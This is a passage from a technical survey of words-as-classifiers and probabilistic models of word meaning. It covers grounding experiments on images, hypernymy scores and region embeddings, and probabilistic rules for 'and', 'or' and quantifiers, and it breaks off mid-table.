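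Schlangen and colleagues ran each region through GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, because a list of features as simple as the one for puzzle pieces would not distinguish a giraffe from a bus. They took the 1,024 numbers in the layer just before the network's final classification and added seven features for the region's position and size and the orientation of the photograph. They trained a classifier for every word with at least 40 occurrences, which was 429 to 682 words per collection. For each positive example, they drew five negatives at random from regions whose descriptions did not contain the word.

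| Collection | Descriptions | Words per description | Accuracy | Random choice | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReferIt | 120,000 | 3.4 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| RefCOCO | 140,000 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Google RefExp | 100,000 | 8.3 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The classifiers came fairly close to more complex neural models on short descriptions, but not on long ones. Many errors came from how the program combined words. Given "second person from left", for example, it chose the leftmost person.

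How the method chooses negative examples affects what a score means. If people called a dog only "dog", its picture can serve as a negative example for *animal*. Schlangen and colleagues describe the classifier's task as predicting how likely people would be to use the word for a region, which differs from whether the word is true of it. *Animal* was among their best classifiers, but they measured its performance against the same descriptions, so the result shows that the classifier predicts usage well.

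They also tested the two groups of features separately. On ReferIt, accuracy was 0.60 with the seven additional features alone, 0.53 with GoogLeNet's 1,024 alone and 0.65 with both. The order was the same on RefCOCO (0.55, 0.44 and 0.61). The seven features, which a person could name, were thus more useful on their own than GoogLeNet's 1,024 unnameable ones, perhaps because *left* and *right* are common in these descriptions.

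Schlangen and colleagues can examine each word separately, which they count as an advantage. They scored each word's classifier by average precision, which is close to 1 if the classifier ranks the regions people used the word for above the others. The mean over 793 words was 0.73. Almost all of the 155 best classifiers were for concrete nouns such as *giraffe* and *mug*, while colour words averaged only 0.60. Green was easy to learn on the puzzle table, where colour was an input. Schlangen and colleagues suspect that GoogLeNet's features suit colours less well because it was trained to recognise kinds of object.

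Position words did even worse, at 0.54, although position was among the named features. The negative examples may again be the cause, since many things on the left of a photograph have descriptions that don't mention their position.

### Testing a classifier by showing it things

Researchers call this link between words and perceived things grounding. It adds a way to inspect a classifier, because anyone can feed in an object and look at the score. In *Composing and Embedding the Words-as-Classifiers Model of Grounded Semantics*, Moro, Black and Kennington (2019) did this with plain images of single colours. They ran the images through GoogLeNet and applied the classifier for *water* to the results. The probability depended on the colour, and they concluded that classifiers learn the typical colours of objects, although GoogLeNet's features have no visible entry for colour.

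Grouping words by their logistic regression weights produced no meaningful groups. When each word was instead given a small neural network with three hidden units, grouping words by the networks' weights produced sensible groups, such as one with *cat*, *dog*, *horse*, *cow*, *sheep* and *animal*. These groups show only which words have similar classifiers, as cosines do for word vectors, and don't explain the individual weights.

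Moro and colleagues also tried decision trees, partly because people can read them. A decision tree classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 0.64 to 0.55 with trees two questions deep. The questions would also be hard to interpret, since they are about unnamed features (for example, whether feature 512 is above some value).

The classifier for *water* therefore passes the third test of inspection, at least for objects that someone thinks to try, but fails the first. Testing with chosen images works just as well on a neural network that nobody can read, and it shows only how the classifier responds to those images. If the weights were readable, people could also find its mistakes about things nobody has tried.

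### Pixies made from images

In *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data*, Yinhong Liu and Guy Emerson trained Functional Distributional Semantics on observed entities too. They used Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images annotated with a box around each object and triples such as *computer*, *on*, *desk*. After they removed rare words, 2.8 million of these triples and 1,595 words remained.

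Another image-recognition network, ResNet101, produces 1,000 numbers for each box, and a standard compression method reduces them to the pixie's 100. A relation such as *on* has no box, so its pixie comes from the whole image. Because these pixies consist of real numbers, Liu and Emerson replaced the earlier world model with a Gaussian distribution over all three pixies. They could calculate this distribution directly from the data, without the sampling that had made the 2016 model slow.

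Each word again has a logistic regression, but the utterance formula from the text-trained models replaces randomly drawn negatives. The formula lets the truth values stay close to 0, as Emerson had anticipated in the Pixie Autoencoder. Over 1,000 random images, the truth values of all the words added up to an average of only 0.83 per image, although any picture of a dog should make at least *dog* and *animal* true.

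Liu and Emerson then added the term from the Pixie Autoencoder that rewards a high truth value for the observed word, and the sum rose to 25.5. The chance that a classifier scores a positive example higher than a negative one also rose, from 0.79 to 0.86 for object words but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for relation words. Guessing would give 0.5. But agreement with human judgments of word similarity got worse, so a good score on a word-similarity test does not show that the truth values are believable.

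The table compares several other models to the version that lacks the extra term. EVA is a word2vec-style model trained on Visual Genome's annotations but not its images. "Averaged images" represents a word by the mean features of the boxes labeled with it.

| Model | MEN | SimLex-999 | GS2011 | RELPRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.639 | 0.431 | 0.171 | 0.117 |
| EVA | 0.543 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
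| Averaged images | 0.420 | 0.190 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Word2vec, 1 billion words of text | 0.641 | 0.384 | 0.265 | 0.381 |
| GloVe (also word vectors), 6 billion words | 0.717 | 0.409 | 0.293 | 0.432 |

MEN tests whether words are related, as *coffee* and *cup* are, and SimLex-999 tests whether they are similar. GS2011 compares verbs in context, and RELPRON tests whether a model can find the right descriptions of a term, such as "a building that shows films" for *theater*. The RELPRON figures measure how highly a model ranks the right descriptions, and the other figures are correlations with human ratings.

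The classifiers beat every other model trained on Visual Genome, and on single words they did about as well as text vectors trained on far more data. However, Liu and Emerson could use only the test items that Visual Genome's vocabulary covers, which left 169 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999. The classifiers' lead over GloVe on those pairs could easily be due to chance (p < 0.15). On the two tests with context, the text vectors did much better. Liu and Emerson point out that many of the words in those tests are rare in Visual Genome and their classifiers for relations are weak.

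The trained model can also take only words as input and infer the pixies. *Horse* becomes more probable for an animal that has a tail, and *bear* becomes more probable for one that has paws. The highest truth value in this example was only about 0.58.

### Classifier weights inside a language model

Moro and colleagues had also used the weights of their classifiers as word vectors. In *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, Kennington and Schlangen put such vectors into a small language model, ELECTRA-small. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they trained a logistic regression on 100 images for the word and 300 images for other words, using features from CLIP, a network that links images to text. They kept each classifier's weights as a visual vector and combined it with the word's ordinary embedding in one of three ways while training the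 language model on web text.

| Embeddings | MRPC (F1) | WNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Visual vector appended | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Visual vector added | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Multiplied, number by number | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The MRPC task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the WNLI task is to judge whether a sentence still follows when one of its pronouns is replaced by a particular noun phrase. Kennington and Schlangen call the gains from multiplication significant and take them as a sign that visual information can enrich a language model.

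The gain on WNLI, from 0.49 to 0.56, is about 5 sentence pairs if it was measured on the development set, or 10 if it was measured on the test set. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) gives the sizes of these sets as 71 and 146 pairs. Kennington and Schlangen don't specify which set they used, but the test answers are not public, so researchers often report results on the development set, as *EmbBERT* (2025) does. Random guessing on the 71 development pairs would give scores that vary by about 0.06 from one attempt to the next.

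A program that ignored the sentences and always gave the more common answer would get the same scores as multiplication on the development sets, 0.56 on WNLI and 0.81 on MRPC. In those sets, 40 of the 71 WNLI pairs have the answer "no", and 279 of the 408 MRPC pairs are paraphrases. The program would also beat all four models on the WNLI test set, where 65 per cent of the answers are "no" according to *GLUE* (2018). The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the images helped.

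It also prevents the kind of inspection that the classifiers allowed. Kennington and Schlangen note that they discarded the classifiers after extracting the weights, so nobody can show the finished model a kite and test whether *kite* is true of it. They propose to keep the classifiers, apply all of them to an object in view and pass the list of probabilities to the language model. Each number would belong to a known word, so the parts of this vector would be readable, even though the parts of the classifiers themselves were not. In 2025 they were still trying to build such a model.

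### Words for things nobody can photograph

A word must describe something visible for a classifier to learn it from images. Schlangen and colleagues trained a classifier for every frequent word in the descriptions, including *of* and *that*, and most of the 128 worst classifiers were for words other than nouns.

Moro and colleagues downloaded 100 images for each of 30,000 common English words, whether or not the word names anything visible. The resulting vectors correlated only 0.157 with human ratings on SimLex-999, compared with 0.339 for GloVe. Combining the two gave 0.326, slightly less than GloVe alone, but raised the score on WordSim-353 from 0.630 to 0.707. Moro and colleagues suspect that abstract words are part of the problem, because people learn them from the words around them. Training each word separately discards that information.

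Liu and Emerson suggest, as future work, training on text and images together so that an abstract word could get its classifier from text. That classifier would again depend on latent pixies.

Another option is to accept that some words have no perceptual classifier. Larsson adopts the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between referential meaning, which lets a speaker identify things, and inferential meaning, which lets a speaker draw conclusions. He uses classifiers only for referential meaning. In a 2020 outline, Schlangen proposed a "concept file" for each word that could hold a definition, the word's place in a taxonomy, a distributional vector and a classifier. A person who has heard that a zebra is like a horse with stripes can talk about zebras, and perhaps recognise one, before seeing any. The file for *democracy* could contain a definition and a vector but no classifier.

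## What can be asked of a classifier that a vector does not answer directly?

Given a thing's features, we can use the classifier for *apple* to calculate how likely the word is to be true of it. If we also know which things are common, we can use the classifier to work out what apples tend to look like and what a speaker probably means by the word in a particular sentence. Comparing it with the classifier for *food* shows which word is more general. A word vector gives only its similarity to other vectors, which is not enough on its own to answer any of these questions.

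### Is the word true of this thing?

We can use a classifier to decide whether a word applies to a particular thing, even a new one, by putting the thing's features into the classifier's formula. But a classifier trained only on text can't judge a real apple, because nobody knows how to measure the apple's latent features.

A classifier can represent a borderline case with a probability near one half. In 1973 the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of vessels. As Emerson recounts in his survey, people consistently used *cup* and *bowl* for typical examples but not for shapes in between, such as a vessel wide for a cup but narrow for a bowl. A good classifier for *cup* should give such a vessel a probability of about 0.5.

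But a speaker who calls one of two identically shaped vessels a cup will almost certainly call the other a cup too, whereas two independent probabilities of 0.5 would make the answers differ half the time. Emerson later proposed a refinement called Bernoulli Fields, in the chapter *Probabilistic Lexical Semantics* (2023), to account for vagueness more accurately.

### What is a thing like if the word is true of it?

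A classifier gives P(true | thing), the probability that the word is true given the thing. The reverse, P(thing | true), is the probability that we are dealing with a particular kind of thing given that the word is true of it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(thing | true) = P(true | thing) × P(thing) / P(true)

P(thing) is the background probability, or how common that kind of thing is before anyone has described it. P(true) is the sum of P(true | thing) × P(thing) over all kinds of thing, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

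Emerson and Copestake explain the difference with bell peppers. The table applies Bayes' rule to their example, with invented numbers:

| | P(true given thing) | P(thing) | P(thing given true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red pepper | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| green pepper | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| purple pepper | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| blue pepper | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| carrot | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The first column contains knowledge of English. A speaker might hesitate to call a blue vegetable a bell pepper, but would be somewhat willing to. The second column contains knowledge of the world, which in this example has no blue peppers. If a grower bred some, the last two columns would change, but the first could stay the same.

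This separates two things that people often call vagueness. The word *bell pepper* leaves the colour open, so it has high values for several colours in the first column. Emerson and Copestake call this underspecification. Someone reading "bell pepper" on a shopping list doesn't know which colour to expect, and the last column describes that uncertainty. Looking at the pepper removes the uncertainty, but looking doesn't help with the vessel between a cup and a bowl, because its shape is already visible and only the choice of word is unclear.

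Answering this question with a classifier requires the background probabilities. In Functional Distributional Semantics, these come from the world model, which Lo and colleagues almost entirely removed to train on longer sentences. The words-as-classifiers models for puzzle pieces and photographs never had a world model.

### What does the word pick out in this sentence?

The examples of the gardener cutting grass and the child cutting a cake come from the philosopher John Searle, who noted that cutting grass can also mean slicing out turf to sell, which is more like cutting a cake. Emerson and Copestake (2017), in *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory*, argue that "cut grass" has fixed truth conditions and is true of both mowing and slicing turf. Mowing is far more common, so listeners assume it unless something suggests otherwise.

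They borrow two terms from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A word's standing meaning is what it means in general, and they represent this by the classifier. Its occasion meaning is what it means in a particular use, and they represent this by a probability distribution over the pixies the word might be describing, given the rest of the sentence. This distribution again comes from Bayes' rule, applied to several linked pixies at once.

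Suppose that *cut* and *grass* fit both situations equally well and that mowing is 99 times as common as slicing turf. After "cut grass", the probability of mowing is 0.99. Suppose also that the classifiers for two other verbs give these values:

| | Mowing a lawn | Slicing turf |
|---|---|---|
| *mow* | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| *slice* | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The probability that the cutting was also a mowing is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.94. For *slice* it is about 0.06. Suppose the speaker then mentions a turf business, which is 200 times as likely to come up if the cutting was for turf. The classifiers stay the same, but the probability of turf-slicing rises to 0.67, so the probability for *mow* falls to 0.33 and the probability for *slice* rises to 0.62.

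We can ask the same question about the people and things involved. If a person is cutting grass, Emerson and Copestake want the model to rate the person as likely to be a gardener, less likely to be an artist and very unlikely to be a flowerpot.

Real models only approximate this calculation. The Pixie Autoencoder describes a sentence by one typical situation, which Emerson acknowledges is a simplifying assumption. It can therefore represent "either mowing or slicing turf" only as a blend of their features, not as two distinct possibilities.

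Some vector models also adapt to the sentence. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so *cut* gets one vector beside *grass* and another beside *cake*. Emerson accepts that such vectors can be interpreted as occasion meanings. But the vector for *cut* beside *grass* doesn't determine whether *mow* is true of the event. To find out, a researcher has to choose a further procedure, such as comparing that vector with one for *mow* and setting a similarity threshold.

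### Is one word more general than another?

*Food* is a hypernym of *apple*, which means it is a more general word. In logic, this means that everything that is an apple is also food. For classifiers, which give probabilities, a natural counterpart is that the probability for *apple* never exceeds the probability for *food* for any given thing.

With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight kinds of thing to check. The sigmoid function always rises with its input, so we only need to compare the inputs. These are 4 × round + 1 × red + 6 × edible − 8 for *apple* and 6 × edible − 2 for *food*.

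| round | red | edible | Sum for *apple* | Sum for *food* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −7 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

*Food* has the higher sum every time, so it is a hypernym of *apple*. This test is stronger than comparing the extensions of the two words in the original four-thing world. If we took the carrot out of that world, *apple* and *food* would be true of the same things, the two apples. The classifiers would still differ, because we can also apply them to edible things that aren't round.

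Checking every combination is impossible with hundreds of features, but there is a shortcut. Lo and colleagues score a pair of words in their follow-up paper, *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications*, with:

s(apple, food) = b_food − b_apple − ‖v_food − v_apple‖

Here b is a word's bias, v is its list of weights, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference between two words' lists. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, that size is the sum of the differences between the weights, ignoring their signs. The biases of *food* and *apple* differ by −2 − (−8) = 6, and their weights differ by 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 5. The score is 6 − 5 = 1, the same as the smallest difference in the table. A positive score means *food* is the more general word. If the words are swapped, the score is −6 − 5 = −11.

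The range of feature values has to be limited, because otherwise two classifiers with different weights would always cross somewhere, and no word could be more general than another. Lo and colleagues therefore count only pixies within a cube or a ball around zero. Their score is also transitive. If it ranks *mammal* as more general than *dog* and *animal* as more general than *mammal*, it must rank *animal* as more general than *dog*.

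Alternatively, one could calculate the probability that *food* is true given that *apple* is. If the four things are equally common, this probability is 0.96, while the probability of *apple* given *food* is only 0.63. But this method also needs background probabilities.

### How vector spaces represent generality

Cosine can't show which of two words is more general, because the cosine of *dog* and *animal* is the same as that of *animal* and *dog*. Researchers have therefore built vector spaces with more structure.

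*Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Vilnis and McCallum, 2014) represents each word as a bell curve in many dimensions, with a centre and a spread. Vilnis and McCallum trained the model on about 3 billion words of unlabelled text, and words with broader meanings tended to get a larger spread. For example, among the neighbours of *food*, *drink* and *meal* have the largest spreads, and *gluten* and *stevia* have the smallest.

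Emerson explains why the height of the curve at some point, its probability density, is not the degree to which the word is true there. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word's probability is spread evenly over a region. If the region for *dog* has size 1, its density is 1, because density times size has to equal 1. If *animal* covers a region of size 100 that includes all the dogs, its density is 0.01. For any dog, the density of *animal* is then a hundredth of the density of *dog*, although both words are true of it. If we counted a word as true only where its density is above one half, *animal* would be false of every dog.

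A Gaussian embedding doesn't store how much of the world a word is true of. Its density is a version of P(thing | true), and we need that missing number to turn it into P(true | thing) with Bayes' rule. *Animal* is true of 100 times as much as *dog*, which would exactly make up for its lower density if things were spread evenly.

Vilnis and McCallum compare two words by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution fits samples from another, rather than treating density as truth. In the example with even spreads, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6, when the distribution for *animal* is fitted to samples from *dog*. It is infinite the other way round, so the measure correctly indicates that *animal* includes *dog* and not the reverse. But a more general word, with a region of size 10,000, would have a divergence of 9.2 from *dog*, even though it includes dogs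 as completely as *animal* does. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (Athiwaratkun and Wilson, 2018) deals with this kind of problem by penalising only divergence above a threshold.

Order embeddings keep one point per word but compare the points differently. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) allows no negative numbers and counts one word as more specific than another if each of its numbers is at least as large as the other word's corresponding number. With *animal* at (1, 1), *dog* at (3, 1) and *cat* at (1, 3), *dog* and *cat* both count as kinds of *animal*, and neither counts as a kind of the other. The most general concept is at (0, 0).

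Vendrov and colleagues trained order embeddings on pairs from WordNet and tested them on 4,000 pairs they had held back, along with false pairs. The model was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 per cent for Gaussian embeddings and 84.2 per cent for a version that used cosine. Chaining together the known pairs, with no learning, gave 88.2 per cent. People compiled WordNet's hierarchy by hand, so this test doesn't show that order embeddings can discover generality in text.

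The same model can place things below the words that describe them. Vendrov and colleagues treated a caption as more general than its image. In a test with 1,000 images, the model ranked a correct caption first 46.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with cosine similarity (45.4 per cent). When they placed images above captions instead, the figure fell to 11.2 per cent.

An order embedding also defines a region for each word, made up of all the points whose numbers are each at least as large as those in the word's vector. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (2018) describes this region as a cone that extends to infinity. Box embeddings instead use a bounded region, which needs only two vectors, one for each of two opposite corners. If a 10-by-10 box for *animal* contains a 1-by-1 box for *dog*, all of *dog* lies inside *animal*, but only a hundredth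 of *animal* lies inside *dog*. With boxes, unlike densities, both words are fully true of any dog.

Boxes and order embeddings thus represent generality as directly as classifiers do, and Emerson considers regions the most promising approach to hypernymy.

Another approach keeps ordinary word vectors unchanged and trains a classifier on pairs of them, using known hypernyms as the right answers. According to Emerson, Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that such classifiers mainly learn which words are common hypernyms. A classifier that has learned that *animal* is a typical general term will accept *dog* and *animal*, but it may also accept *chair* and *animal*.

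### Does training on text make *animal* more general than *dog*?

A classifier model has an obvious way to represent hypernymy, but training doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly. Lo and colleagues tested this in the follow-up paper, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2024.

Methods that learn hypernymy from contexts usually rely on the Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis, which holds that a word's hypernyms also occur in its typical contexts. Whatever people write about dogs, they should also write about animals. Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, found the hypothesis largely valid in a real corpus. But there are exceptions. People write about a lion's mane but rarely about an animal's mane, and in general they choose a word as specific as the conversation requires.

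Lo and colleagues point out that the hypothesis also depends on quantifiers, words like *some* and *every*. Suppose that all animals eat, and that among them only dogs bark and only bats fly. Two small corpora can describe this world truthfully, one with sentences like "some animal barks" and one with sentences like "every dog eats":

| | Contexts in the "some" corpus | Contexts in the "every" corpus |
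|---|---|---|
| *dog* | barks | barks, eats |
| *bat* | flies | flies, eats |
| *animal* | barks, flies, eats | eats |

In the "some" corpus, *animal* has all the contexts of *dog* and more, as the hypothesis predicts. In the "every" corpus, it has fewer than *dog*, because a statement about every animal has to be true of bats as well as dogs. Lo and colleagues left out true sentences such as "some dog eats". If they had included all of them, a word with only one word directly below it in a hierarchy would have had exactly the same contexts as the lower word, as with *animal* and *mammal*.

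This matters because of how the program trains. When it reads "some dog barks", it infers a pixie for something that barks and raises the probability of *dog* for that pixie. "Some animal barks" raises the probability of *animal* for a similar pixie, and "some animal flies" raises it for flying things too, so *animal* ends up at least as probable as *dog* for every pixie. In the "every" corpus, sentences about barking things raise only the probability of *dog*, so *dog* can become more probable than *animal* for something that barks.

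To correct this, Lo and colleagues added their training term for *every*, which uses the hypernymy score. Given "every dog barks", training raises the score between the classifier for *dog* and the classifier for things that bark, and it lowers the corresponding score for made-up sentences such as "every dog is owned".

They tested both versions on artificial corpora made from invented noun hierarchies and from WordNet's real hierarchy of 74,374 nouns. The table shows how often a true hypernym pair scores higher than a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

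| Corpus | Training | Four short chains | Hierarchies of 153 nouns | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | original | 0.990 | 0.994 to 0.995 | 0.940 |
| "Some" | with new term | 0.925 | 0.206 to 0.221 | 0.788 |
| "Every" | original | 0.876 | 0.688 to 0.842 | 0.444 |
| "Every" | with new term | 0.988 | 0.977 to 0.983 | 0.675 |

Lo and colleagues conclude that the original training learns hypernymy from corpora that strictly follow the hypothesis. It did clearly worse on the *every* corpora, though still better than guessing on the small hierarchies. The new term did badly on sentences with *some* instead, usually getting the direction of the 153-noun hierarchies backwards. When they combined the two kinds of corpus and used the new term only for sentences with *every*, the scores were between 0.984 and 0.999, even on WordNet.

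The model can also infer facts that are missing from the text. Suppose the text shows that foxes are mammals but contains too little about dogs to show that they are too. If dogs and foxes share contexts such as barking, their classifiers become similar, and the model infers that dogs are probably mammals as well. In a test on five nouns with missing information, the original model ranked the expected hypernyms above random nouns 92 per cent of the time. Methods that only check whether one word's contexts include another's largely lack this ability.

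### Hypernymy from Wikipedia

Real text doesn't strictly follow either pattern. Lo and colleagues trained their models on 36 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on four collections of word pairs. They compared the models with cosines between count-based vectors from the same corpus and with two measures of inclusion. WeedsPrec is the share of the first word's contexts, weighted by how strongly each is associated with that word, that the second word also has. In the small "some" corpus, with equal weights, WeedsPrec would be 1 from *dog* to *animal* and one third from *animal* to *dog*. The other measure, invCL, also takes into account whether the second word has contexts the first one lacks.

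| Method | Kotlerman2010 | LEDS | WBLESS | EVALution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.701 | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.526 |
| WeedsPrec | 0.674 | 0.897 | 0.709 | 0.650 |
| invCL | 0.679 | 0.905 | 0.707 | 0.620 |
| Classifiers, original training | 0.473 | 0.650 | 0.508 | 0.459 |
| Classifiers, new term at half weight | 0.558 | 0.759 | 0.660 | 0.583 |
| Classifiers, new term at full weight | 0.550 | 0.735 | 0.655 | 0.554 |

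The original classifiers did clearly better than guessing only on LEDS, and their lead on WBLESS was negligible. The new term helped on all four collections, but both inclusion measures still did better on every one. These measures use only count vectors, so the corpus contained information about hypernymy that the classifiers missed. Count vectors make this information accessible because each of their numbers belongs to a known context, so we can check whether one word's contexts include another's.

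Searching for phrases like "animals such as dogs", which state the relation outright, is a better way to find hypernyms in text than either approach. In *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018) found that simple searches for such patterns consistently beat methods based on contexts.

WBLESS sorts its false pairs into types, which shows where the classifiers go wrong:

| Method | Reversed pairs (*animal*, *dog*) | Two of a kind (*dog*, *cat*) | Part and whole | Random pairs |
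|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.511 | 0.369 | 0.683 | 0.924 |
| WeedsPrec | 0.754 | 0.615 | 0.631 | 0.843 |
| Classifiers, original training | 0.596 | 0.288 | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| Classifiers, new term at full weight | 0.783 | 0.625 | 0.527 | 0.691 |

With the original training, the classifiers usually gave a pair like *dog* and *cat* a higher score than a true hypernym pair. The new term corrected this and made the classifiers slightly better than WeedsPrec at telling which of two words is more general. But they were much worse at rejecting unrelated words, which is easy to do with cosine.

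The improvement doesn't show that the model learned to interpret *every*, because Lo and colleagues applied the new term to all the Wikipedia sentences, whatever their quantifiers. The program therefore treated a sentence about one dog as if it were about every dog. The parsed corpus records the quantifiers, but the model has no way to use most of them. For example, "Every excited dog barks" is about things that are both excited and dogs, and the model can't represent that combination as a region.

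## Do word classifiers combine by the rules of logic?

In logic, something is an excited dog if it is excited and it is a dog. Most classifier models learn only single words, so a phrase like "excited dog" needs a rule for combining the classifiers for its words. Researchers have borrowed such rules from logic and applied them to trained classifiers, and others have tried the same with vectors. The comparison between classifiers and vectors therefore depends on which rules each allows and how much calculation those rules take.

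### "And", "or" and "not"

The simplest rule for *and* is to multiply the two probabilities. For *not*, we subtract the probability from 1. The rule for *or* follows from these, because "red or an apple" is false only of things that are neither: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For the four things in the example, the rules give:

| | *red* | *apple* | red and an apple | red or an apple | an apple but not red |
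|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| green apple | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| red ball | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| carrot | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Nobody had to train a classifier for any of the three phrases. But the product of two classifiers doesn't have the same form as either one, because no single list of weights inside one sigmoid function reproduces it. To apply "red and an apple" to a new thing, we have to keep both lists, so the representation grows with the phrase, as formulas in logic do.

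Multiplication assumes that the two truth values are independent given the entity, so once we know a thing's features, learning that it is red doesn't change how likely it is to count as an apple. Redness and being an apple can still be correlated across things, because both depend on the features. Functional Distributional Semantics makes the same assumption when it draws each word's truth value separately for a given pixie.

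The assumption is clearly wrong for "red and red", which gets 0.91 for the red apple instead of 0.95, though it makes little difference when the classifiers are confident. However the two truth values depend on each other, the probability that the red apple is both red and an apple is between 0.91 and 0.95. But for a vessel that scores 0.5 for both *cup* and *bowl*, the probability that it is both could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

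Emerson notes that a large mouse is a small animal, but a small elephant is not. No assumption about independence can solve the problem this raises. Suppose the classifier for *small* gives a two-metre elephant a probability of 0.02. The probability of "small and an elephant" then can't exceed 0.02, although people might well call the animal a small elephant. A logical formula with a single predicate for *small* has the same problem. One remedy is a classifier for *small* that also takes into account the kind of thing being described. It would still miss some of the context, since, as Emerson points out, a mouse is a large animal from an ant's perspective.

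### Red or not red

Fuzzy logic also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but treats them as degrees of truth. The value of a combined sentence depends only on the values of its parts. In a common version, *and* takes the smaller of two values and *or* takes the larger. For a single word, Emerson sees little to choose between fuzzy values and probabilities. Sentences are different, as he shows with a case from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose an object is a reddish orange, and *red* and *orange* each get 0.5:

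| | Fuzzy logic | Probability, colours independent | Probability, exactly one colour true |
|---|---|---|---|
| red or not red | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| red or orange | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Intuitively, both sentences are definitely true, so Emerson finds probability logic more appealing. But the separate probabilities of two sentences aren't enough to calculate the probability that at least one is true. We also need their joint distribution (how likely each combination of truth values is), which two separately trained classifiers don't provide. If we assume independence, "red or orange" gets a probability of only 0.75.

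A program also loses the advantage if it applies the rule for *or* to the numbers 0.5 and 0.5 without recording that they belong to *red* and *not red*. It is then using another version of fuzzy logic, and it gets 0.75 for that sentence too.

### "Every" and "some" as conditional probabilities

In the standard logical theory of quantifiers, a quantifier compares two sets. In "every apple is food", the apples are the restriction and the food is the body. The sentence is true if the things in both sets make up the whole restriction. Emerson and Copestake replaced the sizes of these sets with probabilities, and Emerson (2020), in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them*, gives the conditions for four quantifiers:

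| Quantifier | Condition on the sets | Condition on P(body given restriction) |
|---|---|---|
| *some* | at least one thing is in both | above 0 |
| *every* | everything in the restriction is in the body | exactly 1 |
| *no* | nothing is in both | exactly 0 |
| *most* | over half the restriction is in the body | above ½ |

We evaluate sentences with several quantifiers from the inside out. For "every picture tells a story", we first ask whether there could be a telling that links a particular picture and a particular story. We then ask whether the picture tells some story, and finally whether this holds for every picture. Each step removes one variable, until only a truth value is left.

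The four things in the example are equally weighted. Their probabilities for *apple* add up to 2.00, and the products of their probabilities for *apple* and *food* add up to 1.92, so the probability of *food* given *apple* is 0.96. The probability of *red* given *apple* is 0.50, so "some apple is red" is true, as it should be. But "every apple is food" is false, because 0.96 is less than 1. Worse, "some apple is not food" is true, because the remaining 0.04 is above 0.

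Other weights would produce the same mistake, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. Under these conditions, every sentence of the form "every A is B" is false and every sentence of the form "some A is B" is true. Emerson shows this with a world that contains a single thing, which is red with probability p. "Everything is red" is false and "something is red" is true, whether p is 0.01 or 0.99.

Emerson and Copestake avoided probabilities of 0 and 1 because no later evidence can change a probability of zero. They also calculated that a useful classifier has to be nearly sharp. Of the roughly 10⁷² possible pixies, only about 10⁴² use just a given 200 of the 1,000 units. If those 200 units represent a subject such as rock climbing, and all pixies are equally probable beforehand, a climbing word must be about 10³⁰ times as likely to be true of those pixies as of others in order to indicate a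 climbing pixie. A nearly sharp classifier still doesn't meet a condition that requires a probability of exactly 1.

### Replacing one vague word with many precise ones

Emerson solves this by treating a vague predicate as a probability distribution over precise predicates, each of which is either true or false of any given thing. For example, speakers might each set an exact boundary for *apple*, but in different places, so that 95 per cent of them include the red apple. For each choice of precise predicates, the ordinary rules of logic make a sentence true or false, and the sentence's probability is the share of choices that make it true. In the world with a single thing, "everything is red" and "something is red" now both have probability p.

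With more than one thing, we need to know which precise predicates are in the distribution, and the classifier doesn't determine this. It gives only the share of them that include each thing. Here are three possibilities, all of which agree with the classifiers in the example:

- **Separate draws:** we draw a truth value for each word and each thing independently.
- **One threshold per word:** we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each word, and the word is true of everything that scores above it. Emerson uses a random threshold of this kind for quantified expressions.
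- **A shared threshold:** we draw one random number and use it for all words.

| Sentence | Original account | Separate draws | One threshold per word | Shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every apple is food | false | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1 |
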